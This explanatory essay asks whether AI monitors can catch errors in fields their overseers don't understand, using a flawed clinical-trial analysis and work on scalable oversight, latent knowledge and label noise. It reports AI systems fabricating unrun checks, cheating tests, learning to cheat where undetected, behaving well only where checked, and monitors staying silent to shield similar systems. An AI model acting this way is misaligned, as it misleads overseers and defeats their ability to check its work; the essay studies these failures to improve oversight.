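# Can AI monitors flag failures in domains their overseers do not understand?

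## What a monitor is and what it has to know

An AI monitor is a model, usually a large language model, that reads another AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags what it judges to be wrong. Companies run monitors because AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people have time to review. A monitor's overseers are the people who specify it, label its training data and receive its flags. Its specification is everything that defines what counts as a failure, whether written instructions, labelled examples or a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work.

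A monitor has to recognise a failure before it can report one. Overseers sometimes give AI systems work in fields they do not know well, where they may be unable to describe what a failure would look like. Whether they can still teach a monitor to detect such failures depends on which parts of the monitor rely on their knowledge and on the kind of failure.

### Two errors in a clinical trial

Suppose a team of software engineers asks an AI system to analyse a clinical trial in which doctors randomly assigned 1,000 patients to a blood-pressure drug and another 1,000 to a placebo, then counted strokes. The engineers can read the system's code and its report, but none of them has studied medical statistics.

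The report describes a robustness check that the system never ran, in which it supposedly repeated the analysis without the patients who left the trial early and got much the same answer. A reader can establish this without knowing statistics by comparing the report with the log of commands and finding no matching run. This is a conduct failure, a wrong that someone can recognise without knowing the subject.

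The other error is in the analysis. The system adjusts for each patient's blood pressure six months into the trial, which roughly means comparing only patients whose blood pressure was similar at that point. Statisticians routinely adjust for things like age, but this drug works by lowering blood pressure, so adjusting for it can hide some of the drug's effect.

| | Normal pressure at six months | High pressure at six months | All patients |
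| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | 32 strokes in 800 (4%) | 20 strokes in 200 (10%) | 52 strokes in 1,000 (5.2%) |
| Placebo | 12 strokes in 300 (4%) | 70 strokes in 700 (10%) | 82 strokes in 1,000 (8.2%) |

Among all patients, the drug group had 30 fewer strokes per thousand, but the drug appears to do nothing among patients with normal blood pressure or among patients with high blood pressure. The drug prevented strokes only by moving people from high to normal pressure, and adjusting for pressure removes that effect. In real data, the adjustment may even make a useful drug look harmful, because patients whose pressure stays high despite the drug are probably sicker than patients whose pressure is high on a placebo.

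This is a domain failure, an error that only someone who knows the subject can recognise. Adjusting for blood pressure measured before the trial began would be good practice, and the code for that analysis might differ from the flawed version only in the name of one column. An engineer who had learned the rule of thumb that careful analysts adjust for patients' characteristics might even see the error as a strength of the report.

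Language models can already make some of the comparisons needed to detect conduct failures. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle requests from bank customers, used two models from different families as judges, each of which read about 3,100 episodes. The judges labelled messages in which the agent claimed an action it had not executed or denied one that it had. They were told to ignore compliance with the bank's rules. On denied actions, the reverse of the engineers' unrun check, both judges agreed closely with a human reader. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for one judge and 0.92 for the other.

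Even there, some knowledge of the subject mattered. When a transfer triggers a screening match, the bank's manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer is under standard processing. The judges often labelled this as misleading, and the researchers, who knew the manual, had to exclude those labels. So conduct and domain failures differ in degree, because a false statement is easy to spot unless one has to know which statements the rules require.

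### How overseers build a monitor

Overseers have to decide what the monitor can read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compares monitors that see only the agent's actions and final answer, only its chain of thought (the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer), or everything. Monitors that saw only actions and answers had middling results, and those that saw the chain of thought did much better. But a monitor also has to understand what it reads. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French under a monitor that cannot read French. The monitor has all the evidence but cannot use it. A monitor that doesn't know statistics would have much the same problem with the engineers' trial, because it could read the faulty adjustment without recognizing the fault.

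The quickest way to make a monitor is to write a policy and put it in the prompt of an existing model, which requires no training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model adapted to this use, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. Writing the examples probably requires the most knowledge. To write them for the trial, an engineer would need to know that it is fine to adjust for blood pressure measured before treatment but not for blood pressure measured afterwards, and an engineer who knew that would have little need for a monitor to catch the error.

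Overseers can also give the monitor a much looser instruction. A prompt in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) has the monitor check that an assistant did nothing "that the user or a human supervisor would find concerning". A language model has learned a great deal of statistics in training, so a monitor with this prompt may flag the bad adjustment even though no engineer ever mentioned it. But the standard is still what would concern a supervisor, and the engineers would see that adjustment and not be concerned. Whether the monitor flags it depends largely on whether it takes the phrase to mean what a supervisor would object to at a glance, or after someone had explained the problem.

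The older method is to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further, on labelled examples. OpenAI explains that developers collect thousands of examples that people have sorted into safe and unsafe, and the classifier infers the rule from what the examples on each side have in common, without ever seeing the policy. The labels reflect both what the overseers know and what they miss, so if the engineers label the flawed trial analysis as sound, they train the classifier to accept such analyses. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model.

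Such training may not carry over to failures unlike its examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of insecure code. On further code of that kind, the share of bad cases it missed fell from 59% to zero. But the same monitor missed 86% of cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its coding task to look successful. When the model was instead trained on the whole corpus of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of the loophole cases, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model family and did not try other training methods, but their results are a reason not to assume that a monitor will learn to catch failures its overseers left out of its training.

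Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the monitor produces verdicts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI rewarded verdicts that matched the correct judgements of human experts. A rubric can also supply the score, with points for each criterion that a verdict satisfies. One criterion for the trial might be "points out that the treatment affects the adjusted variable". Someone has to know about the error to write that criterion, or at least to approve it. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric, which human experts can then check. She adds that people find it hard to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to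 hear, so experts may not accept a rubric even when it is precise.

In the setup considered here, a person decides whether each of the monitor's flags is right, whatever method the monitor uses. OpenAI advises policy writers to provide a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review. The reviewer's decisions can become new labels or prompt a change to the policy, so a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag may also make the next version of the monitor worse.

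### What a whistleblower needs

A human whistleblower needs access to the facts, the ability to recognise that something is wrong, the willingness to report it, and a recipient who can assess the report. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) treats whistleblowing as a series of decisions. The observer first decides whether the activity is wrongful, which is easier when the evidence is unambiguous, and then whether to report it. Researchers have studied willingness a good deal. Near and Miceli cite a survey of United States federal employees in which about 80% named the chance of achieving something as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation.

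Their definition of whistleblowing also requires the recipient to be "able to effect action", but not to be able to assess the report. The engineers can stop the trial analysis from going out, but they cannot tell whether a flag about blood pressure justifies doing so. Course material from TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, comes closer to requiring the ability to assess a report, because it says the whistleblower must have evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. Even a reasonable observer may need some training to find the evidence convincing.

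A monitor most resembles an internal auditor, whose job, as Near and Miceli note, includes reporting wrongdoing. Its access depends on what its overseers let it read. Its willingness to report is also a serious question, since a capable monitor might stay silent to protect a system like itself. That problem is separate from ignorance, however, and the rest of the discussion concerns recognition and assessment. People can sometimes assess a failure they would not have recognized themselves. The engineers would probably never have found the bad adjustment on their own, but they might confirm it in an afternoon with a textbook if a flag named it and explained why it biases the result.

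### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How hard a failure is to recognise depends partly on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. In crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, the criteria are clear, success can be verified, and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they couldn't write down the rule they use.

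The difficult cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced model is secretly pursuing its own goal. They also note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are independent, but systematic flaws lead reviewers to share mistakes, which a larger panel will only repeat with more confidence.

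The blood-pressure error is close to crisp for a biostatistician and opaque to the engineers. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "relative hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that experts can supervise easily and non-experts cannot. A domain that the overseers do not understand may be one where they could hire someone with the knowledge, or one where nobody's judgement is reliable. Hiring a biostatistician solves the engineers' problem, but the physicists could not have hired anyone to correct them about the aether.

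Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Many of these methods split a hard judgement into parts that people find easier to check.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Two figures describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of real failures it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. Suppose the engineers' company runs 1,000 analyses, 20 of which contain a serious error, and the monitor raises 65 flags, 16 of them correct. Its recall is 16/20, or 80%, and its precision is 16/65, or about 25%.

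Yang and colleagues report slightly different quantities. Their miss rate is 1 minus recall, here 20%. Their false alarm rate is the share of sound work that the monitor wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at that rate, the engineers would receive three false flags for every true one and could not tell them apart. Guan and colleagues point out that precision drops steeply as failures become rarer, even for a monitor that classifies 99% of failures and 99% of sound work correctly. With one failure per thousand cases, such a monitor's precision would be about 9%.

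To calculate recall, someone must know how many real failures there were. Researchers usually arrange this in advance. Guan and colleagues set agents a coding task that has no honest solution, so any agent whose code passes all the tests must have subverted them. Yang and colleagues kept only cases for which they could assemble a clear pair of good and bad responses. Benchmarks built this way measure recall on failures that somebody was able to identify. In daily use the engineers do not know about the 20 bad analyses, so if the monitor raises no flags, they cannot tell whether there were no failures or the monitor missed them.

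Sandwiching is an experimental design that avoids this problem where experts exist. Non-experts supervise a model on a task that is beyond them, using the method being tested, and experts who took no part in the supervision then check how well they did. The name comes from the model being more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. For the trial, the engineers would review the analyses with a monitor's help, and biostatisticians would then grade their verdicts. The design needs experts whose answers can be trusted, so its results come from domains where some people already have the knowledge the non-experts lack.

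Researchers often summarise such experiments by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a baseline and the best attainable performance that a method closes:

PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the engineers alone judge 60% of analyses correctly, the biostatisticians 90%, and the engineers with a monitor 75%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, and the monitor has closed half the gap. A value of 0 means the monitor made no difference, and a negative value means it made the engineers worse. PGR is also used in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The baseline there is the weaker model's performance, and the ceiling is the stronger model's performance when trained on correct labels. PGR can mislead when the gap is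 small. With a baseline of 86% and a ceiling of 90%, an improvement of two percentage points also gives 0.5, but it may be noise.

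## The argument that monitors miss what their designers cannot specify

The simplest argument against relying on a monitor in an unfamiliar domain has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A monitor learns what to flag from its specification and from nothing else.
2. Overseers cannot specify failures in a domain they do not understand.
3. So the monitor will miss those failures.

The conclusion applies only to domain failures, since the engineers with the clinical trial can tell a monitor to look for checks that never ran, whatever the subject. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises rule out more than they seem to. A monitor might have learned some statistics before anyone wrote its specification. Overseers who can't describe a failure might still specify it by telling the monitor to apply a statistician's standards. And if the specification consists of examples, the monitor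 may extend them to cases its overseers never considered.

Current practice partly fits the argument. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often writes an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria, after it has identified a failure in a model. The failures it lists include getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, exceeding permissions and carrying out other agents' unauthorised requests. A reader can recognise nearly all of these without knowing the subject of the work. OpenAI also observes its models in training and in use, and uses AI agents to provoke misbehaviour. These methods may reveal failures that nobody had listed, but someone still has to recognise them as failures.

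People who write about whistleblowing by machines have mostly addressed a different question, namely what a machine should do once it has recognised a wrong. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that society must protect whistleblowing and perhaps require it of artificial agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he worries about AI workers that would carry out a villainous employer's plans and never blow the whistle.

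Research on supervising AI contains closer parallels to this argument. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, pointed out that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks at the same rate. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to start failing when tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. A monitor that learns from people's labels would presumably have problems at the same point.

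The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar-sounding claim about forecasting. *On Monitorability of AI* (2024) argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems well enough to foresee certain capabilities before they appear. The engineers' monitor, by contrast, reads an existing analysis whose code contains the faulty adjustment. Guan and colleagues treat monitorability as depending on how informative a system's outputs are and how much of that information the monitor can extract, and ignorance of statistics limits only the extraction. Whether Yampolskiy is right therefore doesn't depend on how many bad adjustments monitors catch.

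### Random and systematic errors in labels

Overseers who know little about a domain will label some examples wrongly. Wrong labels do surprisingly little harm if they fall at random.

Take all the analyses that look alike to the monitor, and let p be the share of them that are really flawed. Suppose the labellers get each label wrong with probability e, whatever the analysis contains. The share that they label as flawed is then

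q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best possible classifier flags any analysis that is more likely than not to be flawed. The classifier that best fits the noisy labels therefore makes the same decisions as the one that best fits the true labels. But the noise slows learning. With e = 0.3, analyses with a feature that always indicates a flaw are labeled "flawed" only 70% of the time, so the monitor needs more examples to learn that the feature indicates a flaw.

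Errors that depend on what the analysis contains do not cancel in this way. Suppose the engineers label 1,000 analyses, of which 100 are flawed. In 60 of those, the report describes a check that never ran, and the engineers catch every one. The other 40 adjust for blood pressure measured after treatment began, and the engineers label them all as sound. A monitor that learns these labels perfectly flags 60 of the 100 flawed analyses, so its recall is 60%. But the engineers would measure its recall as 100%, because they would test it on further analyses that they had labelled with the same mistake. Collecting more labels would not help, because 10,000 analyses would include about 400 bad adjustments labelled as sound.

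Now suppose the engineers understand both errors but are tired and overlook 40% of each, so they again miss 40 of the 100 flaws. They label each kind of flaw "flawed" 60% of the time, so a monitor that has seen enough examples and predicts the more likely label will flag all 100.

| | One kind of flaw always missed | Flaws missed at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed analyses the monitor flags | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
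| True recall | 60% | 100% |
| Recall on the engineers' labels | 100% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Precision on the engineers' labels | 100% | 60% |

The engineers count 40 of the better monitor's correct flags as false alarms, so it scores lower than the monitor with the blind spot. Engineers who did not understand the adjustment would count those flags the same way, and would pick the monitor with the blind spot if they chose between the two using their own test.

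Changing the monitor's threshold can repair some of the damage from random errors. If the tired engineers caught only 40% of flaws, even flawed analyses would be more likely to be labelled "sound", and the monitor would flag nothing. But it would still give flawed analyses a 40% chance of the label "flawed" and sound ones no chance, so the engineers could catch every flaw by lowering the threshold. If bad adjustments and good work always carry the same label, no threshold can separate them. Real labelling probably falls somewhere in between. If one engineer in five knew enough about the subject to label the bad adjustments "flawed", those adjustments would score 20%, and the disagreement among labellers would be worth investigating.

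### Why the surviving errors tend to be systematic

Training can also change which errors remain for a monitor to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue this about AI agents that research how to make more capable AI systems safe, work that the researchers define to include monitoring other models' outputs. They are concerned with research that looks compelling but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, and they set aside cases where the research fails and everyone knows it.

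Their central reason is optimisation pressure. Training an agent on people's approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose the engineers' company trains its analysis system to avoid the monitor's flags. The system learns to run every check it reports, but it still adjusts for blood pressure. Flags fall from 60 per thousand analyses to none, which looks like a success, but the monitor's recall falls from 60% to zero because the only errors left are the 40 bad adjustments, which it misses.

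The system may also learn a more general lesson. Greenblatt worries that if people consistently fail to detect a whole category of cheating, training will keep rewarding it, and the most natural lesson may be to cheat whenever people cannot find out. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why punishing detected cheats wouldn't teach the system to be honest in general. Greenblatt replied that it does to some extent, but that it is unclear whether this outweighs the effect of the undetected cheats. He also acknowledged that a system might learn to cheat only in a few specific situations, which could be fine in practice. Christiano and Wiblin report in their publication of Paul Christiano's Hinton Lectures on AI risk that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

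Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures to show that current models already produce convincing false work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The figures are good evidence that models cheat under pressure, but they cover only cheating that researchers knew how to identify.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name an experiment file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it was being tested for scheming. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, so a reviewer who has seen many AI errors might handle such cases quite well. An AI monitor might notice these mistakes more readily than a person,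 or it might be prone to the same ones.

Shared mistakes are a further problem, because many AI systems have the same weights, training data or training methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents that each suggest a new model is safe. The evidence looks overwhelming if the papers are independent, but much weaker if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Similarly, three monitors that each miss 40% of flaws would together miss about 6% if their misses were independent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but 40% if they all missed the same flaws. Greenblatt describes something like this from a machine-learning project he gave to a group of AIs. One produced a scheme that didn't really do what he wanted, and the others carried on with it.

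Finally, very capable systems might rely on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns drawn from vast amounts of data. Even an expert reviewer could not then label the work reliably. Bowkis and colleagues raise this as a possibility for future systems, so it is less relevant to the engineers' trial than the other reasons.

Most fields have some protection against this because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They worry most about safety research on advanced AI, where a mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected it. When feedback arrives in time, it also weakens the argument about specification. If the company could wait for larger trials and see which analyses had given the wrong answer,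 it could train a monitor on those outcomes, and nobody would have to understand the adjustment to produce the labels.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Even if an AI system already contains the information its overseers need, they still have to train something to report it. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research organisation that Christiano leads, set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

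The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose actions for which the predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. The predictor may have had to represent the theft internally to forecast the video correctly, and this internal information about the theft is the latent knowledge.

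To get at it, the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator works out from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there, and gives that answer.
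- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that answer.

Their answers agree on every case that people can judge correctly, so both get a perfect score and the training data give no reason to prefer either. They differ when a thief has fooled the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Adding harder cases by giving the people better instruments and more time would not rule out a human simulator, because it can model a better-equipped person too and will be right wherever that person is right. Favouring the simpler reporter may not work either, according to the Alignment Research Center, because translating a complicated internal model into human terms may be more complex than imitating a person. The Center was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show that these remedies are not guaranteed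 to work, but not that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

The problem is worse here than in the vault because the engineers' labels favour the wrong monitor. A monitor that reported every real flaw would disagree with 40 of their 1,000 labels, while one that predicted what the engineers would think would disagree with none, so training would favour the second. If the engineers had left out the 40 analyses as beyond their competence, both monitors would have fitted the remaining labels perfectly. Overseers are therefore better off labelling only what they are sure of than guessing. But the engineers would not have known to leave those analyses out, because they took the adjustment for good practice.

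### What a monitor may already know

Taken literally, the first premise is false for any monitor built on a large language model, because the model has learned some statistics before any overseer writes a specification. But a model may be able to explain an error and still not report it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes users of Claude Opus 4.5 who found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag. When they asked about a problem directly, the model identified it immediately. The engineers couldn't do this because they wouldn't know which question to ask.

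Greenblatt suggested to Transformer that training gives models a reason not to point out problems in their own work, since doing so would lower their score. If that is the main cause, a separate monitor may do better, because finding fault with another system would not lower its own score. However, if overseers penalised a monitor for every flag they could not confirm, it would have much the same incentive not to report problems.

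An experiment could test whether a monitor misses errors because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its instructions don't elicit that knowledge. A biostatistician would plant errors in a set of analyses. The monitor would review each analysis under a general instruction, then answer a direct question about the step that contained the error. If it missed the error both times, it lacked the knowledge. If it missed the error only under the general instruction, it had the knowledge but the instruction did not elicit it. If it found the error under the general instruction, the first premise would be false in practice for errors of that kind.

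Leike recommends a similar design, in which each evaluator sees either an original answer or a version with a planted flaw, chosen at random, and has to find the flaw if there is one. One weakness, which came up in the discussion of his talk, is that an evaluator might detect that the answer was altered but not understand what is wrong with it. This is especially likely if one AI plants the flaws and a similar AI looks for them, since the second may be good at predicting what the first would do. The planted flaws should therefore resemble errors analysts make naturally, and the comparison should include harmless alterations.

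The results would also depend on how much people have written about the error. Textbooks cover adjustment for variables that the treatment affects, so this is a relatively easy case for a language model. A monitor would have less relevant training text for a new or obscure field. If nearly everyone in a field made the same mistake, the monitor would have learned it from their writing.

### Referring to an expert's standards

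People often rely on standards they could not write down. A patient can ask a surgeon to follow good practice without being able to describe it. Similarly, the engineers could instruct the monitor to flag anything that a competent biostatistician would object to. Replacing the supervisor in the *Spilling the Beans* prompt with an expert takes no extra effort, and the engineers only need to know what kind of expert the work requires.

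If this works, the second premise is false, because the engineers will have specified a failure they do not understand. But the instruction, like the reporter's training, can be read in two ways. The monitor might apply the standards biostatisticians actually hold, or a common impression of them, such as the idea that careful analysts adjust for as many characteristics as possible. The engineers may not be able to tell which one it is applying from the cases they can check.

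Even a monitor that faithfully follows the instruction to flag whatever experts would object to may produce too many flags. A biostatistician could find something to question in almost any analysis, and the engineers would struggle to separate the quibbles from the serious errors. The instruction also doesn't help where the experts are wrong. In 1880, a monitor that flagged whatever physicists would object to would have flagged anyone who denied that the aether existed.

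Researchers could test the idea by running one monitor on the same analyses with two prompts, one mentioning a supervisor and the other an expert. Biostatisticians who had seen neither prompt would then judge the flags. If the expert prompt produced higher recall at similar precision, that would suggest that referring to expertise is enough specification in that field. The test should include many cases where common advice and expert opinion differ, because both readings of the prompt give the same result in other cases.

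### Generalising from the failures people can see

Training might also teach a monitor to find failures unlike those in its examples. Greenblatt describes how developers could put subtle bugs into small AI training runs, reward a model for pointing them out, and use a rubric to check that it had found the right one. He expects a model that gets good at this to find bugs in much larger and more complicated runs. He also thinks that AI systems have improved considerably since GPT-4 even on tasks that are hard to check, and has trouble naming an intellectual task to which none of the progress has transferred.

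Greenblatt's bugs come from people or models that know what a bug in a training run looks like. The engineers could plant programming errors in the trial analysis, but they could not plant the bad adjustment, so they would have to hope that training a monitor on programming errors would also help it catch the adjustment. In the interview, Patel doubted that general ability transfers that well, since the very smart people he knows are not that effective in fields they don't understand well. Greenblatt answered that they would do a pretty good job if they had time to learn, because he considers most domains fairly shallow. A monitor that could consult a textbook before judging the trial would be better placed than a smart person new to the field.

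Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious about what progress on hard-to-check tasks shows. Models have become good at writing, which has no clear criteria of success. But people can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models directly on human feedback. On this account, their improvement at writing is not evidence that ability transfers to work that people can't judge well.

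They distinguish between the true task, which developers care about, and a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model could learn to predict their results very well and still design poor experiments. Even a good proxy has to remain a good one when the model moves from training to real use. Developers cannot measure directly whether the skill has transferred unless they can judge the true task, in which case they would need the proxy less. The alternatives are a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, which nobody has yet, or a better way of judging the true task, perhaps by breaking it into easier parts.

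Researchers can still measure transfer where somebody knows the answers. They could leave one kind of failure out of a monitor's training, then have experts check whether training on the other kinds improved its recall on the missing one. They have to compare the monitor with the same model before that training, because the model may already have been able to detect some of those failures. In this comparison, the small models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned missed more of the loophole cases after training than before.

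Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research completed after a model's training data ended. For example, evaluators could take a statistical method that experts accepted until someone discovered a flaw in it, and check whether a monitor trained before the discovery flags the method. Such cases would be hard to collect, but they would test a monitor on errors that experts had missed, which tests based on current expert opinion cannot do.

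### Assessing a correct flag

Even if the monitor flags the blood-pressure adjustment, the engineers must decide whether to believe a report that a step they consider careful is a serious error. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) divides the work of a whistleblower programme into attracting tips and processing them. The engineers would still have to process the tips that a good monitor gives them.

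A detailed flag can make that easier. Leike observes that when someone names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it unaided. A flag about the missing robustness check could point to the place in the log where the run should be. But Leike acknowledges that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, and the person checking it may then need another AI assistant to look for bugs in the test case. He considers it an open problem to know when to trust an assistant on work that people cannot evaluate directly. A system might also become better than its overseers at telling which tasks they can evaluate, and behave well only on those.

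Explanations help less when a wrong flag comes with an explanation as convincing as a correct flag's. The monitor might object to adjusting for blood pressure measured before the trial, which is sound practice, and support the objection with a fluent paragraph about bias. The engineers would have trouble telling this from the correct flag. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". He expects people to get worse at noticing models' mistakes as the models become more intelligent.

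The problem is worse for warnings about AI itself. Patel told Greenblatt that he would be sceptical of an AI system's opinion on whether AI development was safe, because training might have taught it to express that opinion. Greenblatt shared the concern and added that a company might receive an alarming and justified warning from its models, conclude that their training had included too many stories of doom, and train the behaviour out. Scepticism is reasonable when nobody can tell whether a warning comes from evidence or from a quirk of training, but training the warnings out could leave the models unable to give a true one.

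If the engineers have confirmed 50 of a monitor's flags about unrun checks and found no false ones, they can reasonably trust its next flag of that kind. But they can learn little from that record about how well the monitor judges statistics, because judging a statistical adjustment takes different knowledge from reading a log.

The engineers could have a biostatistician assess the flags. If the monitor flags 100 of the 1,000 analyses, reading those 100 would take a tenth of the time needed to read all 1,000. The engineers could then use the biostatistician's verdicts as labels for the next version of the monitor. This would keep them from dismissing correct flags, but to find any of the flawed analyses that the monitor had passed as sound, the biostatistician would also have to read a random sample of the other 900.

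## Theoretical replies: checking, decomposition and debate

Most proposals for scalable oversight start from the observation that people can often check an answer they could not have produced. If that holds widely, overseers may not need to understand a whole piece of work to supervise it. An AI system could find the flaw, or break the work into parts, and leave overseers a question they can answer. How much each proposal would help the engineers depends on what they would still need to know.

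### Checking an answer and finding one

Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but once someone suggests 89, a single division confirms it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve, gives this difference an exact form. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. NP is the class of problems for which such a procedure can check a yes answer when it also receives the right evidence, called a witness. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker H such that, for every question q,

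the answer to q is yes if and only if H(q, x) = 1 for some witness x

where the length of x is also polynomial in the length of q. For the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the witness is 89. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems but cannot always find them quickly.

This is narrower than the slogan that checking is easier than doing. NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the conjecture does not cover other problems. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. The definition also covers only yes answers. A claim that an analysis contains an error can come with a witness, such as the faulty line, but a claim that it contains no error has no obvious witness, because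 it covers every line. A monitor's flags are therefore easier to check than its silence. Somebody also has to supply H, and an engineer who could write a checker that tells good objections to a trial analysis from bad ones would already know a good deal of statistics.

Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that checking work is easier than doing it well beyond mathematics. Football spectators can tell who is winning, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree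 on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²), so the result is weaker evidence than it looks, and committees can also agree because they share a mistake.

Leike himself gives exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what the pills contain without laboratory equipment, and the market is often full of poor products. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in the model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would miss it in the training code. The engineers are in the same position with the blood-pressure adjustment.

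Christiano makes a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers this as a summary of practical experience and does not argue for it at length.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to Christiano's belief that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Wentworth thinks that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He missed them when he bought it because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects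 people who delegate safety research to AI to get work with flaws they similarly fail to notice.

Neither of them offers much systematic evidence. In the discussion below Wentworth's post, one commenter reported the opposite experience, that looking into a popular product mostly reveals clever ideas behind it. Another made a point that matters more for monitors, that the dangerous cases are those where a reviewer is sure but has overlooked something, since an unsure reviewer can reject the work or ask for a clearer version. That commenter thought good reviewers rarely make this mistake, which may be true of programmers reviewing code. But the engineers would make it with every bad adjustment, because they take the adjustment for a sign of care.

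Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to people who check work without help. A checker doesn't need to know where to look if someone else has pointed out the flaw. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all use AI systems to direct people's attention, though in different ways.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions that no single person could answer. They call it iterated amplification, and it works as follows:

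1. A person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person repeats this a fixed number of times, then combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to predict that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
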